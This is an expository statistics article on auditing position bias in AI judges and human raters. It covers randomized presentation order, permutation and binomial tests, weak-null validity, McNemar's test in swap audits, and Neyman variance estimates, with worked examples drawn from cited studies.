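# Randomizing Presentation Order to Audit Position Bias in AI Judges and Human Raters

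## What order bias is and what randomizing the order provides

Position bias is the tendency to favour an item because of its place in the order of presentation. It affects both judges, which are AI models that compare or score pieces of work, and raters, who are people doing the same job. In an early example, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, asked GPT-4 to choose between two chatbots' answers to a question about business etiquette in Japan. When GPT-3.5's answer came first, GPT-4 picked it and described it as more detailed. When they swapped the two, GPT-4 picked the answer from Vicuna-13B and again gave greater detail as a reason. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* that a verdict that changes with the order is wrong in at least one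 of the two presentations. Swapping the order can therefore reveal an error even when nobody knows which answer is better.

That example is a pairwise choice. A judge can also choose from a longer list, for example by ranking several candidates or picking an option in a multiple-choice question. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, tested 15 judges on both pairs and lists. In batch scoring, the judge reads several items in one context and scores them one after another. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, gave three judges batches of 30 research proposals and collected an accept or reject decision on each in turn.

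Researchers use such verdicts to rank AI models and compare methods, and Li and Ding also describe a judge that screens grant proposals before a human panel reads them. *Rotation Is Not Enough* (2026) also mentions grading students and filtering content. Verdicts can also be used to train new models, which is why *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) treats position bias as a problem in designing training rewards.

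### Why a raw first-slot share proves nothing

When the order isn't randomized, the win rate of the answer shown first can reflect answer quality as well as position bias. Suppose the first answer won 70% of 1,000 pairwise verdicts. A judge with no position bias would produce the same result if the evaluation script always put the newer model's answer first and that model answered 70% of the questions better. A script that tends to put weaker answers first can also hide a strong bias toward the first answer, which might then win only 50% of the time.

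*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) simulates the same problem with 500 patients and a treatment that changes their outcomes by about −0.5 on average, where higher is better. A "perfect" doctor, who knows the effect on each patient, treats only those whom the treatment will not harm. The treated patients then score 2.17 points higher than the untreated ones, so a treatment that is harmful on average appears very beneficial. A doctor who instead decides by coin flip gets a difference of −0.55, close to the true effect. Someone who orders answers by model name, date or expected quality is somewhere between these two doctors, and usually doesn't know where. The rule that decides which order the judge sees is called the assignment mechanism, and an auditor who doesn't know it cannot interpret the log.

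Studies with human raters have the same difficulty. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), workers scored AI responses to tasks from the labour market. The display order was fixed until 4 February and random from then on, giving 12,640 scores under the fixed order and 48,205 under random orders. The slope relating task length to an acceptable score was −0.361 in the fixed-order wave and −0.243 in the random-order wave. This gap may not be due to display order, because scores were not randomly assigned to waves, and the waves also differ in date and possibly in participants and tasks.

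### Notation and the first-slot identity

Suppose a judge compares N pairs of answers, and let u and v be the two answers in pair i. Let W_i(1) be 1 if u wins when shown first and 0 if it loses. Let W_i(0) be 1 if u wins when shown second and 0 if it loses. These are potential outcomes. Each describes how the judge would respond to one order, but we observe only one of them in a single call.

The order effect for the pair is t_i = W_i(1) − W_i(0). The average of t_i over all N pairs, written t, is the position bias in favour of the first slot. It is also the estimand, the exact quantity that the audit sets out to estimate. If the judge must name a winner, there are only four kinds of pair:

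| W_i(1) | W_i(0) | What the judge does | t_i | Chance of a first-slot win under a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | picks u in both orders | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 0 | picks v in both orders | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | picks the first slot in both orders | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | picks the second slot in both orders | −1 | 0 |

The last column follows from a short calculation. Flip a fair coin for each pair. On heads u goes first, and the first slot wins if W_i(1) = 1. On tails v goes first, and the first slot wins if u loses from the second slot, that is, if 1 − W_i(0) = 1. The expected number of first-slot wins for the pair is therefore

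½ W_i(1) + ½ (1 − W_i(0)) = ½ + t_i/2.

Averaging over the pairs gives an expected first-slot share of 1/2 + t/2. This formula has no term for answer quality because a fair coin puts the better answer first half the time on average, even if one model beats the other on every question.

It helps to see what happens with an unfair coin. Let p_i be the probability that u goes first, and let q_i be the average of W_i(1) and W_i(0), which is u's win rate over the two orders. The expected first-slot share for the pair becomes

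½ + t_i/2 + (2p_i − 1)(q_i − ½).

The last term is the error that quality introduces. In the log described above, p_i was 1 for every pair, the average q_i was 0.7 and t was 0, so the formula gives 0.7. Setting p_i to 1/2 makes this term zero for any q_i, so the auditor doesn't need to estimate q_i or model how the judge weighs quality.

If the judge can declare a tie, the identity still holds as long as a tie counts as half a win for each slot, but it does not hold for the share of outright wins.

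Zarei and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, so their data can be used to check the arithmetic. With the source article printed before the two summaries, the judge DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first slot both times on 52.25% of pairs and the second slot both times on 1.00%. So t is 0.5125 and the first-slot share should be 75.6%, which matches the share they report. In the same layout, GPT-5-mini's winner changed with the order on 27.1% of pairs, but the changes went almost equally in both directions (15.42% towards the first slot, 11.67% towards the second), so t is under 0.04 and the first-slot share is about 52%. A share near one half therefore doesn't rule out order effects, because they can roughly cancel.

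### Three sources of chance

Run the same audit twice and the numbers will differ, for up to three reasons, and they support different conclusions.

One source of randomness is the coin flip that set the order of each pair. In *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*, Athey and Imbens (2016) recommend basing the analysis on this source alone, holding the items and their potential outcomes fixed and treating only the assignment as random. Uncertainty remains even if the audited pairs are the only ones of interest, because we see the verdict on each pair under one order and not the other. Ronald Fisher described randomization as the "reasoned basis" for inference, and the auditor knows the exact distribution of the coin flips, having made them. Exact tests and confidence intervals for position bias both rely on that knowledge, and their conclusions apply to these pairs and this judge.

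The judge also adds randomness, since a language model produces text by sampling. Zarei and colleagues sent identical prompts to their judges three times. Even at temperature zero, which is supposed to suppress sampling, GPT-4o-mini changed about 2% of its verdicts between passes and GPT-OSS-120b changed 12% to 15%. For judges like GPT-OSS-120b, it is better to treat W_i(1) and W_i(0) as probabilities of winning. The order effect t_i is then the difference between these probabilities, and the identity holds in expectation over both the coin flip and the judge's sampling.

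A verdict can change between orders by chance, so not every changed verdict is an order effect. A judge that picks u with probability 0.7 from either slot has no order effect, but two calls in opposite orders will name different winners 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Half of those changes favour the first slot and half the second, so the estimate of t stays centred on zero even though the count of changed verdicts is high. Only repeated calls in the same order can separate chance changes from order effects. Shi and colleagues measure repetition stability separately from consistency across orders, and over more than 150,000 evaluations they found that random chance does not explain the position bias they saw. Without repeats, an auditor can still treat the judge's random draws as fixed and reach conclusions about that one run, but not about the judge's underlying probabilities.

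Randomizing the order does not correct for how the items were chosen. A claim about pairs outside the audit needs either a random sample from a defined population of pairs or an argument that the new pairs resemble the audited ones. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, limit their randomization tests to fixed items and named configurations of the judge. Shi and colleagues found that position bias depends strongly on the gap in quality between the answers, so an auditor can raise or lower t just by picking closer or more unequal pairs. Zheng and colleagues deliberately made their test hard by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asking judges to compare the two near-equivalent answers. The bias they measured is weak evidence about pairs in which one answer is plainly bad.

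### Two conditions that the coin does not supply

Writing the potential verdicts on pair i as W_i(1) and W_i(0) assumes no interference, meaning that the verdict on pair i depends on that pair's order and not on the order of any other pair. Without this condition, each pair has a potential verdict for every combination of orders in the audit, which is 2^100 potential verdicts per pair in an audit of 100 pairs, and a pair no longer has a single defined order effect.

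Separate calls with no shared context make the condition plausible for pairwise choice, although Usami and colleagues still treat it as an assumption. It is hard to believe when items are judged in a batch. Li and Ding found that Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came right after an acceptance. This is consistent with carryover, the influence of an earlier item or verdict on a later one. Moving one proposal also changes what comes right before other proposals, so the auditor has to treat the whole batch as the unit with potential outcomes and draw a new random order for each batch.

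The batch is then the unit of randomization, since each batch gets its own independent draw. Counting these units correctly matters more than counting calls. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) tests how the format of a written theory affects the code that a language model writes from it. The experiment used 16 coin flips to assign formats for 320 calls, and the paper identifies its 16 blocks as the independently randomized units. It also states no interference as a condition of the analysis. By the same count, an audit that draws one random order and reuses it for 200 batches has only one unit.

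The remaining condition is that "first" means the same thing in every call. A change in prompt layout can easily break this condition. Zarei and colleagues placed the source article either before or after the two summaries, and in seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the slot next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 leaned heavily towards the first slot when the article came first (t of about 0.51) and towards the second when it came last (t of about −0.18). An auditor who mixed the two layouts equally would report a bias of about 0.16, which doesn't describe the judge's behaviour in either layout.

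Labels cause a similar problem. The post *Your LLM Judge may be biased* describes an older model, Llama 2, classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The model seemed to prefer the last option, but when the experimenters listed option "(B)" above option "(A)", it preferred the first option, now labeled "(B)". In most pairwise prompts the first answer is also labeled "Assistant A", so randomly swapping the answers shows only the combined effect of position and label. That may be enough if the real evaluation uses the same labels, but to separate the two effects, the auditor has to randomize the labels as well. A provider that updates the model halfway through an audit also breaks the condition, since Usami and colleagues treat any change of model version, prompt template, rubric, decoding, parser or serving system as a new judge configuration.

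### Randomizing and counterbalancing

Counterbalancing means arranging the orders so that each item appears equally often in each slot. For pairs, the usual form is the swap audit, which shows the judge every pair in both orders. Randomizing refers to how each order is chosen, not to how often each item appears in each slot, though people often use the two terms interchangeably.

Choosing the order by coin flip can leave the two orders unbalanced. With 20 pairs, a fair coin puts one model's answers first at least 14 times or at most 6 times in about 12% of audits. The identity still holds because it describes averages over coin flips, but the result of a single small audit can be far off. For this reason, Zheng and colleagues called random positions the more "aggressive" remedy, effective at large scale. In their own experiments, they swapped the order and declared a winner only when the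 same answer won in both orders.

A swap audit has no such imbalance, and it reveals both potential outcomes for every pair, up to the randomness of the judge's own sampling. But if the schedule is fixed, the audit doesn't protect against other things that change along with the order. Suppose the script runs all the pairs with u first on Monday and all the swapped pairs on Tuesday, and the provider alters the model overnight. The design is balanced, but the order effect can't be separated from the effect of the update. Usami and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. Their initial study covered both orders of every pair on a deterministic schedule, and because drift over time and carryover could have been correlated with the order, they reported no randomization-based p-value for that study.

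An auditor can both balance the order and randomize it, either by showing each pair in both orders and flipping a coin for which order runs first, or by choosing at random exactly half of the pairs to have u in the first slot. For batches, Li and Ding use a Williams square, a fixed set of orders in which every item fills each slot equally often and follows every other item equally often. They add randomness by drawing again, for each block of batches, which proposal takes which place in the square.

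## Permutation tests of order bias

When an auditor has set the orders at random, a permutation test can check whether order changed any verdicts, using only the verdicts and the rule that produced the orders. The idea goes back to a tea experiment that Ronald Fisher described in 1935 and that *Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2025) retells. A colleague claimed to taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. Fisher prepared eight cups, four of each kind, and served them in random order. There are 70 ways to choose four cups out of eight, so a person who can't taste the difference has a 1 in 70 chance of sorting every cup correctly. Fisher could work out this probability without knowing how people taste tea, because it depends only on how he ordered the cups.

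### The test step by step

Suppose a judge compares eight pairs of answers, a fair coin sets the order of each pair, and the first slot wins seven times. The auditor then takes these steps:

1. State the sharp null, which is the hypothesis that order changes no verdict on any audited pair. In the notation above, W_i(1) = W_i(0) for every pair.
2. Fill in the missing verdicts. The judge saw each pair in only one order, but under the sharp null the same answer would have won in the other order too.
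3. Redraw the orders by the procedure that the audit actually used, which here means eight new coin flips.
4. Recompute the statistic. The winners stay the same, but some of them are now in the other slot, so the number of first-slot wins changes.
5. Do this for all 2^8 = 256 possible assignments and find the share that give a result at least as extreme as the real one. That share is the p-value.

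Four first-slot wins are expected, so the results at least as extreme as seven are zero, one, seven and eight. These results come from 1 + 8 + 8 + 1 = 18 of the 256 assignments, so the two-sided p-value is 18/256, or about 0.07.

An audit of only eight pairs can hardly produce stronger evidence. At the usual 5% threshold, the test rejects the null only if the first slot wins all eight pairs or none of them (p = 2/256, about 0.008). If a judge with a large bias picks the first slot in both orders on half of the pairs and is consistent on the rest (t = 0.5), the first slot would win all eight pairs in only 1 audit out of 16. With 100 pairs, the auditor needs 61 first-slot wins to reject the null, and this judge would reach that number almost every time. A judge that picks the first slot in both orders on 20% of the pairs would reach it in only about 46% of audits.

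### Why the count is binomial

The auditor doesn't have to list the 256 assignments, because the number of first-slot wins has a known distribution. Under the sharp null, each pair has one answer that wins in either order, so the first slot wins exactly when the coin puts that answer first, which has probability 1/2. The coins are independent, so with n pairs and no ties the number of first-slot wins is exactly Binomial(n, 1/2), the distribution of heads in n fair coin flips. This holds for any mixture of good and bad answers.

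It also holds for a judge that samples its text, if the sharp null means that order doesn't change the probability of any verdict. The list of winners then contains no information about the coin flips, so even given the whole list, each winner is equally likely to have come first or second. The judge's random draws can be dependent across pairs, as long as order affects none of them.

If the judge can declare ties, the sharp null implies that a pair that ties in one order would also tie in the other. The coin flips then do not affect which pairs tie, so the auditor can drop those pairs and compare the number of first-slot wins with Binomial(m, 1/2), where m is the number of pairs with a winner. A judge that ties more often in one order than the other violates the sharp null, but this test may miss the difference. The auditor can test for it separately, using the difference in tie rates as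 the statistic.

These tests depend on counting wins by slot, not by answer. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini judge 29 pairs 50 times each, with the order randomized across trials. The paper reports that the first answer won most trials on 21 of the 29 pairs (p = 0.024). But on at least half of the pairs, 96% or more of the trials had the same outcome. If the outcomes refer to slots, the judge kept picking the same slot even when the answers swapped places, so it almost ignored the answers. It seems more likely that the answer counted as first was a fixed answer in the data, or that the order didn't vary. In either case, the fair-coin distribution would not apply, and the 21 wins could reflect answer quality.

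### When there are too many assignments to list

For more complicated statistics there may be no formula, and 100 coin flips have about 10^30 possible outcomes. The auditor can instead draw B assignments at random, count the number b that give a statistic at least as extreme as the observed one, and report

p = (1 + b)/(1 + B).

The added 1 counts the real assignment as one of the draws. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that the obvious formula, b/B, rejects true nulls too often. With 20 redraws and a 5% threshold, it rejects them 2/21 of the time, or 9.5%. It can also produce a p-value of exactly zero. In their example, if a researcher tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 redraws each, about 30 genes get p = 0 even if no gene has any effect, and no correction for multiple testing can remove these false findings.

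The redrawn datasets all reuse the same verdicts, so they are not independent. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) explains that the test is still valid because the datasets are independent once we hold the set of possible rearrangements fixed.

Adding redraws does not always make the test more powerful, as *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* (2026) discusses. At a 5% threshold, the test with either 19 or 38 redraws rejects only if no redraw matches the observed statistic, which is less likely with 38. With 39 redraws, the test can reject even if one matches. If each redraw has a 2% chance of matching, the test rejects 68% of the time with 19 redraws, 46% with 38 and 82% with 39. These jumps become small when the number of redraws, B, is in the thousands. An auditor can also avoid values of B that reduce power by choosing one for which 5% of (B + 1) is a whole number,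 such as 999.

### Redrawing by the rule that set the orders

Suppose the auditor of the eight pairs had put one model's answers first in exactly four pairs, chosen at random, instead of flipping eight coins. There would be 70 possible assignments, as with the teacups, and the number of first-slot wins would no longer be binomial. Ding and Dasgupta (2015), in *A Potential Tale of Two by Two Tables from Completely Randomized Experiments*, show that the permutation test then coincides with Fisher's exact test, which uses the hypergeometric distribution (the distribution for draws without replacement). Under the sharp null, seven first-slot wins are possible in this design only if one model won three pairs and the other won five. Of the 70 assignments, 10 would then give a result at least as extreme, so the p-value is 0.14, twice the p-value for seven wins with independent coin flips.

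If one coin flip sets the order for a whole group of pairs, each redraw must also set the order for the whole group together. An audit of 200 pairs with eight coin flips, each covering 25 pairs, has 256 possible assignments, not 2^200. With a single flip for all 200 pairs, there are only two possible assignments, so the p-value cannot be below 1/2.

Usami and colleagues used a more restricted schedule. In their main study, two judges each compared 102 pairs of answers in both orders under two sets of instructions, one neutral and one strict. The researchers randomized the sequence of these four calls within three groups of 34 pairs. They then kept every outcome at its place in time and reshuffled the sequences 99,999 times within the same groups, because shuffling across groups would have included schedules that the study could not have used. They found no significant average difference between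 the two orders for either judge (p = 0.192 after correction for multiple tests).

### The weak null

Auditors often care more about the average order effect t than about whether order ever matters. Under the weak null hypothesis, t is zero, but individual pairs may still have order effects. GPT-5-mini's verdicts often changed with the order, but almost equally in both directions, so it nearly satisfies the weak null.

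The weak null is harder to test because it doesn't determine the missing verdicts. When the first slot wins a pair, the same answer might have won in the other order, or the first slot might have won again. A t of zero fits any mixture where as many pairs always go to the first slot as to the second. Each mixture can give the statistic a different distribution, and the auditor doesn't know which mixture is right. The auditor still generates the redraws as if order had no effect at all. The test is safe only if large values of the statistic are at least as likely in the redraws as under the true mixture.

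When the judge gives scores, a permutation test can reject a true weak null more often than its nominal level. Suppose a judge scores 100 essays, 20 from the first slot and 80 from the second. The two slots would give the same average score over all 100 essays, but the standard deviation of scores is 2 in the first slot and 1 in the second. Redrawing the slot assignments mixes the two groups of scores, so the test doesn't account for the greater spread in the smaller group. A test of the difference in average scores at the 5% level can then reject a true weak null about 17% of the time.

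Wu and Ding (2018), in *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments*, show that even very large samples don't remove this problem unless the two groups have equal sizes or equal variances. Their solution is to studentize the difference, that is, to divide it by its estimated standard error:

(a₁ − a₀) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀).

Here a, s² and n are the average, variance and number of the scores from each slot. The quantity under the root is Neyman's variance estimator, which on average is at least as large as the true variance. The auditor recomputes the whole ratio in every redraw. The test remains exact under the sharp null, and in large samples it rejects a true weak null at a rate no higher than the significance level.

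In Wu and Ding's simulations, the large-sample result did not hold with five units per group but nearly held with 20. They also found that with three or more treatments, equal group sizes no longer ensure a valid test if the statistic isn't studentized, which matters for lists with more than two slots. When one random draw assigns a whole cluster of units, they apply the same method to cluster totals. Their results for stratified designs require a few large strata and do not extend to many small ones.

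Wins and losses are easier to test than scores. The average of a 0/1 outcome determines its variance, so if u wins equally often from both slots, the variances are also equal. Wu and Ding conclude that the plain difference in win rates is enough for such outcomes in large samples.

### Ordinary tests that cover the weak null

In November 2026, Sudijono, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen proved in *On the Validity of Fisher Randomization Tests under the Weak Null* that for binary outcomes some ordinary permutation tests are valid under the weak null at any sample size. The count of first-slot wins illustrates why. If the weak null is true, the judge picks the first slot in both orders on m pairs and the second slot in both orders on another m. Together these pairs contribute exactly m first-slot wins, however the coins land. The other n − 2m pairs do depend on the coins and contribute a Binomial(n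 − 2m, 1/2) number of wins. The total still averages n/2, but it varies less than the Binomial(n, 1/2) that the test uses, so the p-value is, if anything, too large.

In the audit of eight pairs, the reported p-value for seven wins was 0.07. The true probability of a result at least that extreme is 2/64, or about 0.03, if m is 1, and zero if m is 2 or more. An auditor who rejects the null with the binomial test can therefore conclude that t is not zero, which is a stronger conclusion than rejecting the sharp null alone would support.

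The theorems require that every outcome is 0 or 1 and that each unit has a probability of 1/2 of getting either order. They cover three combinations of design and statistic:

| How chance sets the orders | Statistic | Familiar equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly half of an even number of units, chosen at random, get each order | Difference in means | Fisher's exact test |
| Each unit has its own independent fair coin | Centered Horvitz–Thompson statistic | Binomial test on first-slot wins |
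| Units form matched pairs, and a fair coin for each pair gives one unit each order | Difference in means | Exact McNemar's test |

In all three, the two-sided p-value is valid at every significance level. The one-sided p-value is valid at levels up to 1/2, and this also holds for the null that t is zero or less. The centered Horvitz–Thompson statistic here is the average of (2A_i − 1)(2Y_i − 1), where A_i is 1 if u goes first and Y_i is 1 if u wins. Each term is +1 when the first slot wins and −1 when the second slot wins, so the statistic equals twice the first-slot share minus one. By the identity in the previous section, this is an unbiased estimate of t.

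When the two orders are not equally likely, Sudijono and colleagues prove that doubling the one-sided p-value is enough, provided the assignment is exchangeable (swapping units does not change the probability of any assignment). For a two-sided test, the auditor multiplies the smaller of the two one-sided p-values by four.

The condition about binary outcomes is necessary. Applied to order bias, one of their counterexamples has six answers that would score 0, 0, ½, ½, ½, ½ in the first slot and 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 in the second, so the averages are equal. The experimenter puts three answers, chosen at random, in the first slot and the other three in the second. In 2 of the 20 possible assignments, all three first-slot scores are ½ and all three second-slot scores are 0. The one-sided p-value is then 1/20, so a test at the 5% level rejects 10% of the time although the weak null is true.

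Ties are a third outcome, so the coin-flip theorem as stated does not cover them. But the proof for matched pairs can be adapted, because the difference within a matched pair also has three possible values, +1, 0 and −1. If a tie counts as half a win for each slot, the binomial test on the pairs with a winner remains valid under the weak null.

### McNemar's test in a swap audit

McNemar's test is often used for data with two yes-or-no results per item. It ignores the items whose results agree and checks whether the disagreements split evenly between the two directions. In the design that Sudijono and colleagues study, the two results come from two different units, one assigned to each order. For example, an auditor could match two comparisons on topic and difficulty, then flip a coin to choose which one shows the newer model's answer first, and this randomization justifies the test.

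A swap audit doesn't randomize the order, because it shows the judge every pair in both orders. There is only one possible assignment, so a permutation test has nothing to redraw. If the judge always returns the same verdict for the same prompt, no test is needed either, because a single pair whose winner changes with the order refutes the sharp null. The auditor can also calculate t for the audited pairs directly.

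If the judge samples its text, the sampling can provide the randomness the test needs. If order doesn't change u's chance of winning and the two calls are independent, each changed verdict is equally likely to favour either slot, as with the judge in the previous section that picks u 70% of the time. McNemar's test is then exact. But this justification depends on assumptions about the judge rather than on a random draw by the auditor. Ritzwoller and colleagues describe a similar case where an analyst tests before-and-after differences by flipping their signs at random. The analyst has to assume that the differences are symmetric around zero under the null.

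The swap audit by Zarei and colleagues tested each judge on 1,200 pairs. With the source article first, GPT-5-mini's changed verdicts favored the first slot 185 times and the second slot 140 times. McNemar's test on these counts gives p of about 0.015, so if the assumptions hold, even this judge's slight preference for the first slot is unlikely to be due to chance.

The test has other justifications. An auditor can flip a coin for each pair to decide which order runs first. Under the null hypothesis, a verdict may depend on the time of the call but not on the order, so the coin determines the direction of any disagreement. The study by Usami and colleagues uses this kind of randomness. The auditor can also draw the pairs at random from a larger population, in which case the conclusion is about the average in that population.

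The direction of the changes matters more than their number. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) compares two simple models of a judge. A judge that picks its preferred answer with probability p in either order changes its winner with probability 2p(1 − p) when the order is swapped, which is at most 50%. A judge that ignores the answers and picks the first slot with probability q changes its winner with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is at least 50%. In the paper's data, Llama and Qwen changed less than half the time, so we can't tell from their rates alone whether the cause is noise or a mild position bias. Gemma's behaviour fits a judge that picks the first slot about 88% of the time.

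Researchers also use McNemar's test for other comparisons. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) uses it to check whether rearranging the prompt changes more answers than repeating the call. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) adds a biasing feature to an answer and compares the number of verdicts that go from correct to wrong with the number that go the other way. The test rejects an even split for almost all judges. However, the paper pools these counts over several types of bias, so changes may not be independent if the same item appears under more than one type.

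### Choosing a statistic and interpreting the result

Under the sharp null, the permutation test is valid for any statistic, but different statistics detect different order effects. Suppose the first slot wins 90 of 100 coding questions and 10 of 100 essay questions. It wins 100 of 200 overall, so the binomial test gives p = 1. If the auditor adds the distances from 50 in the two categories, almost no redraw will reach the observed value of 80. The auditor has to choose the statistic before seeing the verdicts or repeat the search for the best statistic in every redraw.

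Usami and colleagues found a pattern of this kind. Under neutral instructions, the judge Qwen2.5-32B chose the answer that the benchmark labels as better on 87.3% of pairs in one order and 77.5% in the other. Under strict instructions, the figures were 46.1% and 71.6%. The two order effects have opposite signs and partly cancel, so the average difference was about 8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The two effects differed by 35 points, and none of the 99,999 redraws produced a difference that large (p = 0.00004 after correction).

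Even this rejection does not prove that answer order caused the difference. The null in that study is that nothing about the schedule affects any verdict, so carryover from an earlier call could also make it false. Usami and colleagues say that their tests cannot separate these explanations from drift in the system that runs the model. Interference between calls adds possible explanations for a rejection, but it does not invalidate a test of such a null, because under the null there is no interference.

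A very small bias can also produce a small p-value. If the first slot wins 5,100 of 10,000 pairs, the binomial test gives a p-value of about 0.047, but the estimate of t is only 0.02. If it wins seven of eight pairs, the p-value is larger, but the estimate is 0.75.

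## Estimating the size of the bias with Neyman's variance

A permutation test can show that order matters, but someone deciding whether to keep using a judge also needs to know how much it matters, with a margin of error. Random assignment makes it possible to calculate that margin too. Jerzy Neyman, a Polish statistician, worked out the method in 1923 for agricultural experiments, and it applies to verdicts almost unchanged.

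### Neyman's formula

Take n pairs in which u is always the newer model's answer. The auditor picks n₁ pairs at random to show with u first and shows the other n₀ with v first, a design that statisticians call complete randomization. If u wins a share a₁ of the first group and a₀ of the second, the estimate of t is a₁ − a₀. It is right on average, because each group is a random sample of the same n pairs. Its variance, over all the assignments that the auditor could have drawn, is

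S₁²/n₁ + S₀²/n₀ − S_t²/n.

Here S₁² is the variance of W_i(1) across all n pairs, S₀² is the variance of W_i(0), and S_t² is the variance of the order effects t_i, each computed with divisor n − 1. The formula holds for scores as well as for wins and losses.

The proof in *A First Course in Causal Inference* takes only a few lines. Let A_i be 1 if pair i has u first and 0 otherwise. Then

a₁ − a₀ = Σ A_i c_i − Σ W_i(0)/n₀, where c_i = W_i(1)/n₁ + W_i(0)/n₀.

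The last sum is the same for every assignment. All the randomness is in which n₁ of the n numbers c_i the auditor adds up, as if drawing n₁ tickets from a box without replacement. The variance of such a sum is (n₁n₀/n) S_c², where S_c² is the variance of the c_i. Writing S₁₀ for the covariance of W_i(1) and W_i(0), this expands to

(n₀/n₁n) S₁² + (n₁/n₀n) S₀² + (2/n) S₁₀.

Since S_t² = S₁² + S₀² − 2S₁₀, replacing 2S₁₀ with S₁² + S₀² − S_t² gives Neyman's formula.

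The minus sign makes the estimate more precise when order effects vary more, which looks odd. With equal groups, c_i is 2/n times the number of orders in which u wins. That number is 1 for every pair decided by position, whichever slot the judge favours, so swapping two of these pairs between the groups doesn't change the estimate. The number is 2 or 0 for pairs with a consistent winner, and these pairs create the noise, because the ones u always wins may fall mostly into one group by chance.

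The auditor can estimate S₁² and S₀² from the verdicts in each group, but not S_t², which depends on how W_i(1) and W_i(0) vary together across pairs. The auditor sees only one of the two for each pair. Neyman therefore dropped the S_t² term. That term can only reduce the variance, so s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀ is on average at least as large as the true variance, and in large samples the interval a₁ − a₀ ± 1.96 standard errors covers t at least 95% of the time. In regression software, the robust standard error labelled HC2 reproduces this estimate exactly, while the default one can be wrong if the groups differ in size.

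A simulation in the same textbook shows how far the estimated variance can exceed the true variance. It has 100 units, 60 of them treated, and pairs the same two sets of potential outcomes in three ways. The true variance was 0.036 when every unit had the same effect, 0.020 when the two outcomes were unrelated and 0.007 when they were negatively related. The estimated variance averaged 0.036 each time, so the 95% intervals covered the true effect in 94.7%, 98.9% and 100% of runs. The textbook warns that conservative intervals can do harm when the outcome is a drug's side effect, because a wide interval may hide a real one. Similarly, if an interval for position bias includes zero only because it is too wide, someone may keep a biased judge.

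When outcomes are wins or losses, Ding and Dasgupta recover part of the missing term, S_t²/n. If the average effect is t, at least a share |t| of the pairs must have an order effect, so S_t²/n is at least |t|(1 − |t|)/(n − 1). In their example, 15 of 20 units succeed in one group and 5 of 20 in the other. Subtracting the bound cuts the estimated variance by 32%, from 0.020 to 0.013, but they caution that the reduced estimate may be too small in small samples.

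### One fair coin per pair

When the auditor flips a separate coin for each pair, the algebra is simpler. Score a verdict X_i = +1 if the first slot wins and −1 if the second slot wins. If F is the first-slot share, the average of the X_i is 2F − 1, and by the first-slot identity the expected value of X_i is t_i. Since X_i² is always 1, the variance of X_i is 1 − t_i². The coins are independent, so the variances add up:

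variance of (2F − 1) = (1/n²) Σ (1 − t_i²) = (1 − mean of t_i²)/n.

This also holds for a judge that samples its text, provided the calls are independent; t_i is then a difference between probabilities. For a deterministic judge, t_i² is 1 if position decides the pair and 0 if it doesn't, so the variance is the share of consistent pairs divided by n.

The mean of t_i² is again out of sight. The auditor can put (2F − 1)² in its place, which estimates t², and the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. Because 1 − (2F − 1)² = 4F(1 − F), the estimated variance is

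4F(1 − F)/n.

Dividing by n − 1 rather than n ensures that the variance estimate is never too small on average. Dividing by n can make its average too low, but by at most one part in n.

If the first slot wins 118 of 200 pairs, F is 0.59 and the estimated bias is 0.18. The estimated variance is 4 × 0.59 × 0.41/200 = 0.0048, the standard error is 0.070, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.32. The first slot seems to win a net 18% of these pairs because of its position, but the figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 32%.

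This interval is too wide by an amount that depends on what the judge would have picked in the other order. If the judge always picks the first slot for 18% of the pairs and picks the same response in either order for the rest, the true standard error is 0.064. If it always picks the first slot for 34% of the pairs, always picks the second for 16%, and is consistent on the rest, the true standard error is 0.050. The auditor should expect 118 first-slot wins in both cases.

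Data from both orders can fill the gap, because for any judge whose calls are independent, the mean of t_i² equals the share of winners that change when the order is swapped minus the share that change when the same prompt is repeated. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a set of political science replications, had a model compare pairs of statements in both orders, and 8.8% of its choices changed in one study and 8.5% in the other. Repeating 493 identical requests changed the winner in 1.4% of cases. If those requests were typical, the mean of t_i² is about 0.07, and a coin-flip interval for this model would be 4% too wide. For DeepSeek-V3.1, whose verdict changed on 53% of pairs when the article came first, the interval would be about 26% too wide if all the changes were order effects.

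The normal approximation behind "1.96 standard errors" fails in small audits. Seven first-slot wins out of eight give an estimate of 0.75 and an interval from 0.29 to 1.21, although t cannot exceed 1. The exact binomial interval for F, converted to the scale of t, runs from −0.05 to 0.99. It includes 0, consistent with the permutation test's p-value of 0.07. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites evidence that normal-approximation intervals are unreliable for evaluations with a few hundred items or fewer, so the exact interval is a sensible default. With 118 wins out of 200, both intervals run from about 0.04 to 0.32.

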